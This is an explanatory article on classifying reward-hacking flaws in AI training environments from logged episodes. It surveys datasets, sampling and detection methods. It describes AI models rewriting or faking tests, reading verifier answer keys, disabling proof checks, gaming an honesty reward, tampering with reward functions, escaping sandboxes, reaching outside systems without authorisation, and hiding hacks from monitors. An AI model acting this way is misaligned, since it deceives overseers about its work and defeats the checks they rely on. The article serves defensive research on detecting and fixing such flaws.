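# Building taxonomies of reward-hacking flaws from logged training episodes

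## What is a taxonomy of environment flaws, and why build one from training logs?

A taxonomy of environment flaws classifies the defects in training tasks that let an AI model collect reward without doing the work. To build one, developers read the records of what a model did during training, work out how it got its reward, and trace that back to something they could have built differently in the task. Much of the method comes from sociology, where researchers have spent six decades turning interviews and field notes into categories.

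### Training against a verifier

Reinforcement learning is a stage of a language model's training in which the model practises tasks and a score determines which of its behaviours become more common. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at the start-ups that build training tasks, describe this process in a newsletter from the research organisation Epoch AI. The model receives a task and a set of actions it can take, such as running code or clicking buttons. A grader scores the model's attempt, and the training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to favour whatever succeeded.

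The verifier is the program that does the scoring. On coding tasks it is often a suite of unit tests, short programs that call the model's code and check the results. On mathematics problems it may be a symbolic checker, and on more subjective tasks a second language model with a rubric. The environment consists of the verifier, the task, and the files and tools the model can access. Barber and Denain warn that the industry uses "environment" loosely, with some builders meaning one container with one task in it and others a whole collection. An episode is one complete attempt at one task, as recorded in the log. Papers also call it a "rollout", "run" or "trajectory".

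Algorithms such as GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) draw a group of attempts at the same task and compare them. In the set-up of *F-GRPO* (2026), a paper on a variant of that algorithm, attempt *i* earns

$$R_i = R_w + (R_c - R_w)\,c_i$$

where $R_c$ is the reward for a correct answer, typically 1, $R_w$ is the reward for a wrong one, 0 or −1, and $c_i$ equals 1 if the attempt is correct and 0 if it is not. The route the model took does not enter the formula. In a running system, correctness itself does not enter it either, because no program can look that up. The training code has only the verifier's verdict, so in practice $c_i$ equals 1 whenever the verifier accepts the attempt.

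That substitution matters most on hard tasks. If every attempt in a group gets the same score, the model learns nothing from the group, so several of Barber and Denain's interviewees want at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. If the model tampered with the tests in its only success, tampering is the only behaviour the update reinforces. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) calls it almost tautological that successful cheating in training strengthens the tendency to cheat, and cites some supporting evidence from Alibaba's Qwen Team.

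A model under training can sometimes reach the checker that scores it, or something the checker reads. Some work on verifiers does not allow for this. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), for example, describes rewards from deterministic checkers as "reliable and not directly manipulable by the policy" (the model). That description holds when the model has no such access.

### Reward hack, exploit and flaw

A reward hack is behaviour that earns reward without accomplishing the intended task. In a well-known example from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an agent learned to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but it scored on average 20 percent more than human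 players.

Definitions of reward hacking differ mainly in scope. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, limits the term to cases where an agent exploits a weakness in the evaluation process, and treats it as closely related to specification gaming, the broader tendency to satisfy an objective as written but not as intended. NIST, the US standards agency, applies the term to training in which a model converges on unintended solutions that score well. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) also excludes cases where a developer deliberately leaks the answers, because a reward hacker has only the access that a normal evaluation provides.

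Suppose a model has to fix a bug in a small repository. The verifier runs the repository's tests and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass, but the person who packaged the task left the test file writable. In one episode, the model fails to find the bug, opens the test file, and replaces the checks with lines that print a message and cannot fail. The tests pass and the model gets the reward, which makes this a reward hack. The exploit is what the model did to get the unearned reward, in this case rewriting the tests. The flaw is the property of the environment that let the exploit work and whose repair would stop it. Here, the flaw is that the model could write to the test file, which the verifier used to decide the reward.

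*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) reports almost exactly this behaviour during reinforcement learning. The researchers gave a model write access to its tests, without prompting it to use that access, and it learned to replace the assertions with print statements. They made the tests editable deliberately, to have a clean case to study, and they concede that restricting permissions on the tests is generally simpler than the intervention they were studying on the model's internals.

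The difference between an exploit and a flaw matters when a developer repairs the task. If the developer adds a rule that rejects any test file full of print statements, the next model might delete the failing tests instead. Making the file read-only, or having the verifier run its own clean copy, prevents both exploits. Neither repair stops a model from reading the tests and hard-coding the expected outputs, because that exploit depends on a different flaw, which is that the model can see the tests.

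*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler case from evaluation runs. A model had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program, the kernel, checks every proof. The model submitted source code with a setting that turned off the kernel check. The paper argues that rejecting submissions that mention the setting would block only one way to exploit the flaw, which was that a submission could include settings for its own checker.

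A task can also have a flaw that a given model doesn't exploit. On another task in the same collection, which involved matching customer records, one agent worked out the answer from the data and another downloaded the hidden answers, and both got the same reward. So an honest episode isn't evidence that the environment is sound. The second agent's file was also correct, which is why a reward hack is defined by whether the agent did the intended task rather than whether its output is right.

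### What the log of an episode holds

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides a log into inputs, execution and outputs. In the bug-fixing example, the inputs are the task text, the system prompt and the list of tools. The execution is the model's reasoning, each command it ran and whatever the command printed. The outputs are the final files, the verifier's output and the reward.

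Real logs are often less complete than that. Access to reasoning traces depends on the model and the set-up (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*). An available trace may also be incomplete. Wang, Low and colleagues found at OpenAI that better pretraining lets models do more of their reasoning without writing it down (2026, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*). Missing instructions are a more basic problem. Kirgis and colleagues point out that classifying reward hacking requires the full set of instructions and constraints, because looking up a solution online may be cheating in one task and ordinary research in another. They also want the log to include the grader's input, rubric and decision.

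A transcript also leaves out what happens outside the model's session. Zheng and colleagues' list of what is missing includes which directories the host attached to the model's workspace, how the host assembled the verifier's inputs, and where the final score came from. In the bug-fixing example, a transcript shows the model rewriting the test file, but not whether the verifier ran that copy or a clean one from elsewhere. If the verifier ran the clean one, the exploit failed and the supposed flaw does not exist.

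Zheng and colleagues measured the gap, again with evaluation tasks. A language model that saw only the task, the transcript and the outcome correctly judged whether the agent had used a forbidden route 36 percent of the time. Their own checks, which also used host records, were right 96 percent of the time, excluding 18 of 144 runs on which the checks gave no verdict. A team that wants to classify flaws later should decide before the training run to keep the verifier's inputs, because they may be impossible to reconstruct afterwards.

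### What the classification is for

A developer can't tell from the number of hacked episodes how many flaws there are to repair. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports 3,632 hacked episodes from an audit in which three frontier models were asked to cheat on 1,860 benchmark tasks. The hacks came from 409 tasks, 22 percent of the total, or about nine hacks per hackable task. The number of flaws differs from both counts, because many tasks may share one flaw if the same person packaged them, and a single task can have several. One task in the audit could be hacked in three independent ways, using fake packages, fake processes or fake binaries.

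Sorting by flaw also shows which repairs are worth making. Zheng and colleagues traced the exploits in 178 task packages and examined what several isolation measures would each have prevented. In four of their seven classes of failure, running the verifier in a separate environment from the model's would have protected between 82 and 95 percent of the exposed packages. It would not have fixed verifiers that treat a crash as a pass, or tasks whose success criterion was too weak. A developer whose flaws fall mostly in those last two classes should focus on rewriting verifiers.

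A codebook is the written form of a taxonomy. It lists the categories and gives each a definition, rules for what belongs and what does not, and examples. This gives a new reviewer a place to start, which has some commercial importance because Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named robustness against reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, and one founder said that checking for it takes "many many iterations".

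Comparing training runs also depends on the codebook. If test-rewriting falls from forty episodes in one run to five in the next, the repair may have worked, or the model may have switched to another exploit. After the Qwen Team blocked certain GitHub actions, for example, agents tried to get around the block with other commands, according to Rogero. The drop could also come from annotators changing what they count, which only stable definitions can rule out.

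All of this also applies to evaluation logs, and most of the published evidence comes from evaluations or from runs in which researchers asked models to cheat. Training logs have the advantage over both of recording the exploits that the algorithm is currently reinforcing, in environments that the developer is likely to reuse.

### Categories from theory and categories from logs

Researchers can define the categories before reading any logs. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses theory to sort hacks into four levels by where the exploitation happens. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) takes six categories from earlier literature and applies them to 15,247 training episodes from games, simulated robots and custom-built environments. Such a scheme is quick to apply, makes separate studies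 comparable, and can include flaws that no model has exploited yet.

Its weakness is that it misses flaws nobody imagined. Kirgis and colleagues argue that even the most rigorous evaluators cannot foresee every shortcut, and the BenchShield annotations give some idea of the size of the problem. For each causal route to unearned reward, annotators recorded the enabling condition, which is the first observable property of the environment that the route relied on. Of these conditions, 43 percent fitted none of the defined classes. That figure overstates the gap, since roughly half of the notes on the unclassified cases describe attempts that relied on something the verifier never accepted. But another fifth of the notes describe a single recurring pattern missing from the list, in which the verifier opened the model's file in a format that can execute code on loading, so the model could run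 its own code during grading.

Categories drawn from the logs would have included that pattern if someone had read the right episodes. But they may fit only those logs. A flaw that no model has found won't appear in them, and categories built from a weak model's episodes may work poorly for a stronger one.

*Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares failure categories that its automated system drew from agent logs with lists that human experts compiled from about 500 logged episodes on each of three benchmarks. The study covers ordinary failures, not reward hacks. The system recovered between 74 and 91 percent of the experts' failure types, depending on the benchmark. It also found patterns for which the experts had no label, such as an agent that announces a change of plan and never carries it out.

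The procedure for getting from records to categories comes from grounded theory, which the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss set out in *The Discovery of Grounded Theory* in 1967. They wanted to show that researchers could build a theory from their material instead of starting with one to test. The book gave little practical advice, and later writers, including Strauss, filled in the techniques. In open coding, the analyst gives short descriptive labels to what happens in each document, without a fixed list to choose from. In axial coding, which Strauss and Juliet Corbin described in 1990, the analyst links those labels by cause, condition and consequence and groups them into categories. Some grounded theorists consider axial coding optional, but it seems hard to do without for environment flaws, because the analyst has to identify which condition in the environment led to an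 action being rewarded.

Analysts of reward hacks can also repair a supposed flaw and run the task again, a check that sociologists mostly lack. In one of Thaman's evaluation episodes, OpenAI's o3 model found a folder of grader metadata and copied the answers from it. With the folder removed, the same model solved the task honestly, which is good evidence that access to the folder was the flaw.

To build a taxonomy from training logs, the analyst first chooses a sample of episodes, because there are far more than anyone could read. The analyst then codes the episodes one at a time, groups the codes into categories of flaw, and records the categories in a codebook. A second annotator independently applies the codebook to the same episodes to test whether two readers agree on what the definitions cover. The analyst stops reading when further episodes no longer produce new categories, and revises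 the codebook if an exploit in a later run fits none of them.

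## Where do the published classifications of reward hacks come from?

The most detailed published classifications of reward hacks come from sources other than a language model's training logs. One team took its categories from earlier papers and applied them to games and simulated robots. Another had a model write examples on request, and a third told models to cheat and sorted the results. These origins limit what a developer can reuse. A category from the literature may not correspond to a flaw that a developer could fix in an environment, and when researchers stage the hacks, the counts partly reflect how they staged them.

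### Categories taken from earlier papers

Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that the six categories they applied to training episodes were not new. They contributed ways to measure them. The categories are specification gaming (satisfying the reward as written while violating its intent), reward tampering (interfering with the mechanism that issues the reward), proxy optimisation (pursuing a measure that tracks the real goal poorly), objective misalignment (departing systematically from the intended behaviour), exploitation patterns (using bugs in the environment) and wireheading (modifying how the agent itself receives or processes reward).

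Each category has a detector, a program that flags suspicious episodes. A detector can measure something different from what its category means. The detector for specification gaming compares the reward with a separate measure of the true objective and flags an episode if the ratio of the two is too far from normal. The detector for objective misalignment flags sequences of actions that would be improbable in ordinary episodes. Exploitation patterns is the category closest to an environment flaw, but its detector only flags extreme scores. It doesn't identify which bug the agent used, and it might also flag an agent that had simply become very good at the game.

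Some of these detectors work only if the true objective can be measured separately from the reward. Three researchers and two industry practitioners defined it by proposing a measure for each environment, then rating the proposals over three rounds until they agreed. For an Atari game, the measure might be whether the agent completed it. A team training a language model on coding tasks usually has no separate measure, because the verifier is already its best measure of success.

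The episodes came from five Atari games, four simulated robots, three grid-navigation tasks and three environments that the researchers built to elicit hacks. Three experts labelled 2,156 of the 15,247 episodes and judged 21.3 percent of them to be hacked. Specification gaming made up 39.8 percent of those hacks, proxy optimisation 31.2 percent and objective misalignment 18.7 percent. Labelling the other 13,091 episodes by hand would have cost too much, so the researchers counted an episode as hacked if at least three of the six detectors flagged it.

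The researchers acknowledge that this is circular, because detectors built around the six categories can't show whether those are the right six. They therefore report accuracy only for the expert-labelled episodes and treat the rest as exploratory. The voting rule is also a problem for anyone building a taxonomy, because each detector looks for a different kind of hack, so an episode counted only if it resembled three kinds at once. In 18.3 percent of the detector-labelled episodes, only one or two detectors raised a flag, and the researchers found that these were often subtle hacks that didn't fit neatly into any one category. An analyst looking for missing categories could start with those episodes.

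Because the study used training runs, it could report when hacking appeared, which can't be determined from evaluation logs. Hacking usually emerged between episodes 200 and 800, gradually in 67 percent of cases and suddenly in 24 percent. These figures need some caution because the dataset can't contain the whole of each log. Fifteen environments with ten random seeds each make at least 150 runs, so the dataset averages at most about a hundred episodes per run.

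Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) later applied the six categories to coding, although nobody had designed them for it. Their paper, *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, describes the categories as a classification of coding hacks and sets out to add detail. It cites the study under the title of its January 2026 revision, *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*. The 15 environments in the study's original version include no coding tasks, so Deshpande and colleagues took the coding detail from five other papers, on subjects such as tampering with unit tests and gaming a grader's stylistic preferences.

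The resulting taxonomy, that of a dataset called TRACE, has 54 kinds of hack in 10 groups. The groups fall under four headings according to what the hack targets: the test suite, the quality of the solution's code, the sources of information available to the model, or the system the code runs on. The six original names are not used as headings.

Sorting by target brings the scheme closer to a classification of flaws, but a single group can still contain different flaws. The test modification group includes deleting a failing test and weakening an assertion, and one repair would stop both, as in the bug-fixing example. The test case targeting group includes hacks that need different repairs. One is hard-coding the expected outputs, which a developer would fix by hiding the tests. Another is type coercion, where a loose comparison accepts the text "5" in place of the number 5, and a developer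 would fix that by rewriting the comparison.

Other kinds count as hacks only under certain verifiers. Comment flooding (writing more lines of comments than of code) can earn undeserved reward if a grader scores documentation, but it is just untidy code if the task is graded only by unit tests. An annotator therefore has to know how the verifier works before applying the label, even though the definition doesn't mention the verifier.

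### Episodes made to order

Deshpande and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write episodes to match their taxonomy rather than applying it to logs. They gave the model the name and description of one kind of hack and told it to search the web for one or two real incidents as inspiration, then write a long, realistic conversation in which a coding assistant gradually starts using that hack. For honest episodes, they took a kind of hack and asked for a similar situation in which the assistant does the work properly. Three software engineers reviewed the results and accepted about 81 percent. The final dataset has 517 episodes, of which 249 are honest.

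The researchers wanted to test whether language models can spot hacks, and a varied set of known examples suits that purpose. The set doesn't show how often each kind of hack occurs, because the number of examples of each kind depends on how many the researchers requested and how many the engineers accepted. The engineers rejected more examples in the subjective groups, such as the one for deliberately inefficient code. The exercise also couldn't have revealed a missing category, since the model wrote from the list and the engineers picked their labels from the same list.

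The model also wrote the TRACE episodes without an environment. The prompt asked it to write the output of each command itself, so no verifier scored the work and there is no flaw to find or repair. An analyst can use TRACE to learn what a hack might look like in a transcript, but not to practise tracing one back to its cause.

Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench*, used real environments and real verifiers. While reviewing tasks for a benchmark of command-line work, they noticed that an agent could get past more than 15 percent of the verifiers. They then collected 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks and added to each an instruction to look for ways to pass the verifier without solving the task as intended. More than 40,000 trials produced 395 candidate tasks. The dataset contains 6,289 trials from a second, more thorough round with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1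 Pro and GPT-5.4. Of these, 3,632 are confirmed hacks, 1,216 are honest solutions and 1,441 earned no reward.

Bercovich and colleagues confirmed 331 tasks as hackable. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* reports the same number of hacks from the same number of tasks, but puts the number of confirmed hackable tasks at 409. Even a count of hackable tasks seems to depend on what the researchers accept as confirmation.

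They sorted the hacks into 11 categories, and a hack can belong to more than one. The eight largest were these:

| Category | Hacks | Share of all hacks | What it covers |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Hollow implementation | 2,243 | 62% | The solution passes the tests but contains no real logic |
| Output spoofing | 1,071 | 29% | The model fabricates the expected output |
| Constraint loophole | 849 | 23% | The solution meets the letter of the task and violates its intent |
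| Structural extraction | 529 | 15% | The model reads the verifier's code or an answer key |
| Binary hijacking | 428 | 12% | The model replaces or alters system tools or standard libraries |
| Algorithmic simplification | 339 | 9% | A trivially simple method happens to pass |
| Mutable-input tampering | 322 | 9% | The model changes shared data through a side channel |
| Keyword gaming | 312 | 9% | The model adds dead code to satisfy a check of the source text |

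The remaining three are metric spoofing (236 hacks), security downgrading (80) and deceptive rationalisation (38). All 11 add up to 6,447 labels, or about 1.8 per hack.

The paper doesn't explain how the researchers arrived at these categories, or whether people or a language model assigned them. It says only that they depend on "the strategy adopted by the agent". Some of the names are so specific to terminal work that they seem to come from reading episodes, but a reader can't tell whether the researchers wrote the list before or after seeing the hacks. People outside the team also can't apply the scheme with confidence, because each category has a one-line description and no rule for borderline cases.

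The categories overlap partly because they describe different things. Hollow implementation refers to the finished solution, structural extraction to how the model got its information, and deceptive rationalisation to what the model said about its own conduct. An agent that read an answer key, copied the answers into its output and wrote no working code could reasonably get three labels for one act.

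The largest category, hollow implementation, is among the least informative for a developer. A hollow implementation could have passed because the tests were too weak, because the model could see the expected answers, or because the model had altered something the tests relied on. Structural extraction points much more directly to a flaw, since the model could read something it should not have been able to.

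The proportions also depend on the instruction to cheat and on the models and benchmarks used. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task honestly in 42 percent of its trials despite the instruction, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in under 2 percent. Two thirds of the hacks came from one benchmark, SETA. The set-up may also explain the small number of deceptive rationalisations, since a model with permission to cheat has little reason to present its cheating as legitimate work.

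A smaller scheme comes from evaluation runs. A dataset hosted by Harbor, a framework for running agents on tasks, contains 1,000 runs on the benchmark Terminal Bench 2, most of them contributed by a team called DebugML. It separates cheating at the level of the harness, the software that runs the agent, from reward hacking at the level of the individual task. It labels 469 runs as harness-level cheating, 373 as task-level reward hacking, 4 as refusals and 154 as clean. These counts add up to 1,000, so each run has only one label, whereas hacks in Terminal Wrench average almost two. Deciding roughly where the cheating took place may be easier than naming the agent's strategy, but a developer who has only these two broad classes must still do most of the diagnosis. With so few clean runs, the dataset was plainly selected for testing judges, and its proportions don't estimate how often agents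 cheat.

### Hacks that laboratories found in training

The companies that train large models have the logs that these studies lack, but they have published little from them. The fullest recent account is Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), released in August after the company's models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems. According to the post, by spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them, and hackable or misconfigured ones were turning up faster than staff could remove or repair them.

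In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. During the freeze it flagged over 10 percent of the environments for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks and misconfiguration. It doesn't say how many environments had each problem, or what kinds of hack it found. Unlike the academic studies, Anthropic counted flagged environments, and each one could account for a single hacked episode or many thousands.

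Automated monitors flagged environments as flawed, and people then reviewed the flags. In some cases reviewers dismissed correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. A taxonomy built only from confirmed cases would leave out the flaws that reviewers wrongly dismissed, especially the kinds they find hardest to believe.

Anthropic describes one case in enough detail to be useful for classification. In February it discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its model Mythos Preview. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in code comments and replies, even on tasks that never mentioned a reviewer. Anthropic attributes the habit to other environments whose prompts mentioned one. The model was also gaming a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats.

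The reviewer notes are hard to explain with any method that reads episodes one at a time. In an episode from a task without a reviewer, an analyst would find suspicious behaviour but nothing in the environment to explain it, because the model had learned the habit in a different environment. To find the cause, the analyst would need logs from the whole training mix, in the order training used them, and a codebook that allows a behaviour to have its source outside the episode.

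Anthropic also deliberately trained a model on 80 of its real environments that a model had hacked in at least one training run or that its quality reviewers had found to be hackable. The resulting model was willing to tamper with its own reward function and to break out of simulated sandboxes. The company therefore has at least 80 environments known to be flawed, identified partly from logs. These are close to ideal material for a taxonomy of flaws, but the post doesn't classify them.

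Two 2025 studies bear on what training logs would contain. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) cites OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* for the danger that a model will learn to disguise its hacks if a monitor's verdict feeds into the reward. If that happens, the later logs of a run become harder to classify than the earlier ones, and a fall in recorded hacks may only mean that the model hides them better. *SimHack* also cites Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* among several papers on how reinforcement learning can find a rare hack and rapidly amplify it.

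Deng and colleagues have also produced what may become the largest public set of training logs with labelled hacks. It covers 325 training runs and more than 19.3 million episodes, in which two small Qwen3 models learned to solve programming problems. They plan to release it. They built a known flaw into each environment, and the reward was

$$r = 0.5\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{compiles}] + 3\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{passes the real tests or the loophole check}]$$

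where each bracketed term equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A hack that satisfies the loophole check thus earns as much as a correct solution. In one environment the prompt names a test function without showing it, and the model can get full reward by supplying its own version. In the other the model can see a few example tests and get full reward by passing only those.

The researchers label each episode as hack, correct or other. In the first environment, they label an episode a hack even if the model solves the problem correctly, as long as it also supplies a rigged test function, because they take this to show an intent to cheat. The same episode would be honest under a definition that counts an episode as a hack only if the model has not done the intended task.

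The second environment shows how such a broad label can hide an important exploit. Among the episodes that passed only the example tests, ordinary wrong solutions were relatively common and clear hard-coding was much rarer, but hard-coding eventually dominated training. An analyst who ranked exploits by their frequency early in the run would have put hard-coding near the bottom.

### Comparing the sources

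| Work | Source of episodes | Source of categories | Unit labelled | Who labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shihab and colleagues | Training, on games, simulated robots and small custom environments | Earlier literature | Episode | Three experts for 2,156; detectors for 13,091 |
| Deshpande and colleagues (TRACE) | Synthetic | The six categories above and five other papers | Episode, with several labels allowed | The generating prompt set the label; three engineers reviewed it |
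| Bercovich and colleagues (Terminal Wrench) | Elicited, on benchmark tasks | Not stated | Hacked episode, with several labels allowed | Not stated |
| Harbor | Evaluation | DebugML's definitions of cheating | Episode | Unclear |
| Anthropic | Training, in production | Broad headings such as reward hacking and broken tasks | Environment | Automated monitors, then human reviewers |
| Deng and colleagues (SimHack) | Training, with two flaws built in | Fixed in advance by the researchers | Episode | Automatic detectors |

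None of these combines training logs from production environments with published, detailed categories. Such logs do exist. In a later post about the same security incidents, Anthropic describes searching roughly 481 million of its own transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning environments, for signs that a model had reached the internet. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The one transcript Anthropic released with the post came from an evaluation.

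Because so few training logs are public, outsiders can't estimate how common each kind of flaw is in the environments companies now use. The available proportions describe Atari games and simulated robots, or what three models did when told to cheat. A developer deciding which flaws to fix first should count them in their own logs rather than rely on Terminal Wrench's ranking, even if their tasks look similar.

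The published categories apply to other settings better than the counts do. If structural extraction happened on a public benchmark, a developer has reason to check whether models in training can read the verifier too. The developer could turn the TRACE and Terminal Wrench lists into a set of searches, for example for commands that open verifier files or change tests, and run them over a whole training log. But both lists should stay provisional. Reinforcement learning favours hacks that a model finds by chance and can repeat, which may not be the ones that a capable model devises when someone asks it to cheat. A codebook based on these lists therefore needs a residual class from the start, and someone has to read the episodes assigned to it.

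Scarcity also makes the methods hard to check. If a company reported that its environments had nine classes of flaw, nobody else could code the same episodes and see whether they also arrived at nine. The SimHack logs could help once they are public, because their flaws are already known. A team could hide the labels, give the episodes to analysts who knew nothing about the set-up, and record whether they identified both flaws and how many episodes they had to read. This would be an easy test, since there are only two flaws and both are deliberate, but a procedure that failed it would not be worth trying on production logs.

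## Which episodes should be read?

The 325 training runs that Deng and colleagues recorded, in which small models attempted short programming problems, averaged about 59,000 episodes each. An analyst who spent five minutes on every episode of one such run would need almost 5,000 hours, so anyone who builds a taxonomy works from a sample. Reading suspicious episodes finds rare exploits faster, but only a random sample can show how common those exploits are.

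### Random sampling

Suppose a kind of exploit occurs in a fraction $p$ of episodes. The probability that $n$ episodes drawn at random include at least one example is $1-(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.95 and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. An exploit that occurs in 0.1 percent of episodes therefore takes about 3,000 episodes to find, or 250 hours at five minutes each. At the end of that the analyst may have only one or two examples, which is a thin basis for defining a category.

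Some of this work is avoidable. A reward hack has to earn reward, so an analyst can set aside the episodes that earned none. If a tenth of the episodes earned reward, every kind of hack is ten times as frequent among those that remain. This also removes failed exploits, which can show where an environment's defences work and what the model may try again.

Spreading the sample across tasks also helps. Algorithms such as GRPO produce 16 or 64 attempts at the same task, and a second attempt will often show the same flaw as the first.

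### Reward as a guide

The simplest approach is to read the episodes with the highest reward. This works where scores are open-ended, as in the boat-racing game, because an abnormal total can reveal an exploit. But most tasks for language models are pass or fail, so successful hacks and honest solutions get the same top reward.

A sudden jump in reward may mean that a model has found an exploit or that it has learned something useful. Many exploits also appear without a jump, as most did in Shihab and colleagues' study of games and simulated robots. Averaging can hide jumps too. If a model goes from never passing to always passing on 1 percent of the tasks, mean reward rises by one percentage point, which nobody would notice on a chart of the whole run. Plotting reward separately for each environment makes such a change much easier to see.

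Disagreement between the reward and a second check is more informative than the reward alone. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems whose prompts contained the correct answer, disguised as a problem ID. To find out whether the model had used the answer, they replaced it with a wrong one and asked again. They counted a response as a hack if the model was right with the correct ID and wrong with the false one. After training, the model answered 67.9 percent of test problems correctly when the prompt gave away the answer, which would have looked like healthy progress on the reward curve, but it solved only 5.7 percent by this stricter test. A model trained on clean prompts solved 48.4 percent.

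The second check must not share the verifier's flaw. A correct solution that the model copied will pass any set of tests, however thorough. Swapping the planted answer catches copying only when the analyst already suspects where the answer came from.

Disagreement also turns up ordinary mistakes, because a program with a bug may pass the example tests in the prompt and fail the hidden ones. In the environment with visible examples, Deng and colleagues exclude such programs with a strict rule under which an episode counts as a hack only if the program passes every example and none of the other tests. But the rule also misses a hard-coded program that returns 0 for every unfamiliar input if 0 happens to be correct for one of those other tests. An analyst choosing what to read, rather than counting hacks, would do better with a looser rule.

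### Suspicion scores

A suspicion score is a number, usually from a language model, for how likely an episode is to contain a reward hack. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) scored 3,000 evaluation runs, in which agents repaired faults in live software systems, from 0 to 1 and divided the scores into tiers. A score of at least 0.3 puts an episode in the attempt tier, which covers behavior such as probing for solution files and mostly consists of actions that did not affect the outcome. A score of at least 0.85 puts it in the exploit tier, where the agent typically devised a strategy for passing the checks without making the intended repair. An episode in the exploit tier that also earned the reward counts as a successful exploit.

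The lower threshold suits an analyst looking for new categories, since a tentative probe can reveal a flaw that a later model will exploit fully. Successful exploits matter most for training because they are the ones the algorithm reinforces.

But the thresholds are hard to interpret without knowing which model judged the runs. Four language models scored the same 2,272 runs and placed 15, 20, 28 and 68 percent of them at 0.3 or above. A team reading every episode in that range would have had about 340 to read with the most lenient judge and 1,550 with the strictest. Two of the judges put no runs in the exploit tier.

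The judges agreed more on how to rank the runs by suspiciousness than on how to categorize them. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra put only 51 percent of runs in the same category, but the rank correlation between their scores was 0.85 (1 would mean an identical order). It therefore seems safer to read as many of the top-ranked episodes as the team can manage than to rely on a fixed threshold.

Some episodes have no score because the judge refused to assess them. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to judge 696 of the 3,000 runs, while Gemini 3.8 Flash refused none. Fu and colleagues treat the refusals as abstentions. The analyst should sample the refused episodes as a separate group and read some of them too. A judge may be more likely to refuse when an agent's conduct resembles an attack on a computer system, and a taxonomy of exploits needs to include those episodes.

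A judge can also miss a hack because it doesn't recognise it as one. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had found a bug's official fix in the repository's version history. Claude Opus 4.6 was shown the agent's command and called it "a routine investigation step". When asked again with a description of the known exploit, it flagged the command immediately. This was a single case, and the judge saw one command out of context, but the problem is likely to be general. Suspicion scores work best for kinds of hack that somebody has already described.

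### Clusters that an expert labels

With clustering, the analyst doesn't have to describe the hack in advance. The analyst groups episodes by similarity, reads a few from each group and decides what the group contains. Wang and colleagues group responses by what they call gradient fingerprints. A response's gradient is the direction in which to change the model's weights to make that response more likely. They compute it for a small set of extra weights attached to five of the model's layers, then compress the result to 1,024 numbers. They hypothesise that an honest solution and a hack involve different computations, and so produce different gradients even when the written reasoning looks equally plausible.

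A standard algorithm then divides the fingerprints into two clusters. An expert reads the 16 responses nearest the centre of each cluster and decides which cluster is the hacking one. Every response gets a score

$$S = \frac{e^{-d_{\text{hack}}}}{e^{-d_{\text{hack}}} + e^{-d_{\text{honest}}}}$$

where the two $d$ terms are its squared distances from the two centres. A response close to the hacking centre gets a higher score.

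Wang and colleagues tested this on responses from successive checkpoints of their training runs. On coding problems, the method had an F1 score of about 80 percent (F1 combines the share of hacks caught with the share of flags that were right). A language model judge that read the written reasoning scored about 10 percent. The judge, Qwen2.5-32B, was fairly small, so a stronger one would probably have narrowed the gap.

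The "expert" in these experiments was a language model, GPT-5.3, and it overestimated how many examples were honest. At the first coding checkpoint, it labeled every example it read from the cleaner cluster honest, but only 59 percent of that cluster was honest according to the answer-swapping test. The method still succeeded because it only had to identify the worse of the two clusters.

Building a taxonomy requires reading more than the 16 responses closest to each cluster's centre. Those are the most typical, so an analyst who reads only them will see only the most common behaviour in each cluster. It would be sensible to also read some responses from the edges of each cluster and any that lie far from both centres. Two clusters also can't separate several kinds of hack from each other. The method's accuracy fell when a third group of responses appeared late in training on logic puzzles.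 It also fell on the mathematics problems once more than 90 percent of responses were hacks.

Computing time also limits the method. The paper reports an average of 2.8 minutes per response, which would come to about 4,700 hours for 100,000 episodes. It makes more sense to compute fingerprints only for a smaller sample.

### Comparing groups with Hodoscope

Hodoscope, a tool by Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan released in April 2026, searches for behaviour that is common in one group of episodes and rare in others. The groups might come from different models on the same tasks, or from the same model on different tasks. In four steps, the tool produces a short list for a person to review, without classifying the behaviour as good or bad.

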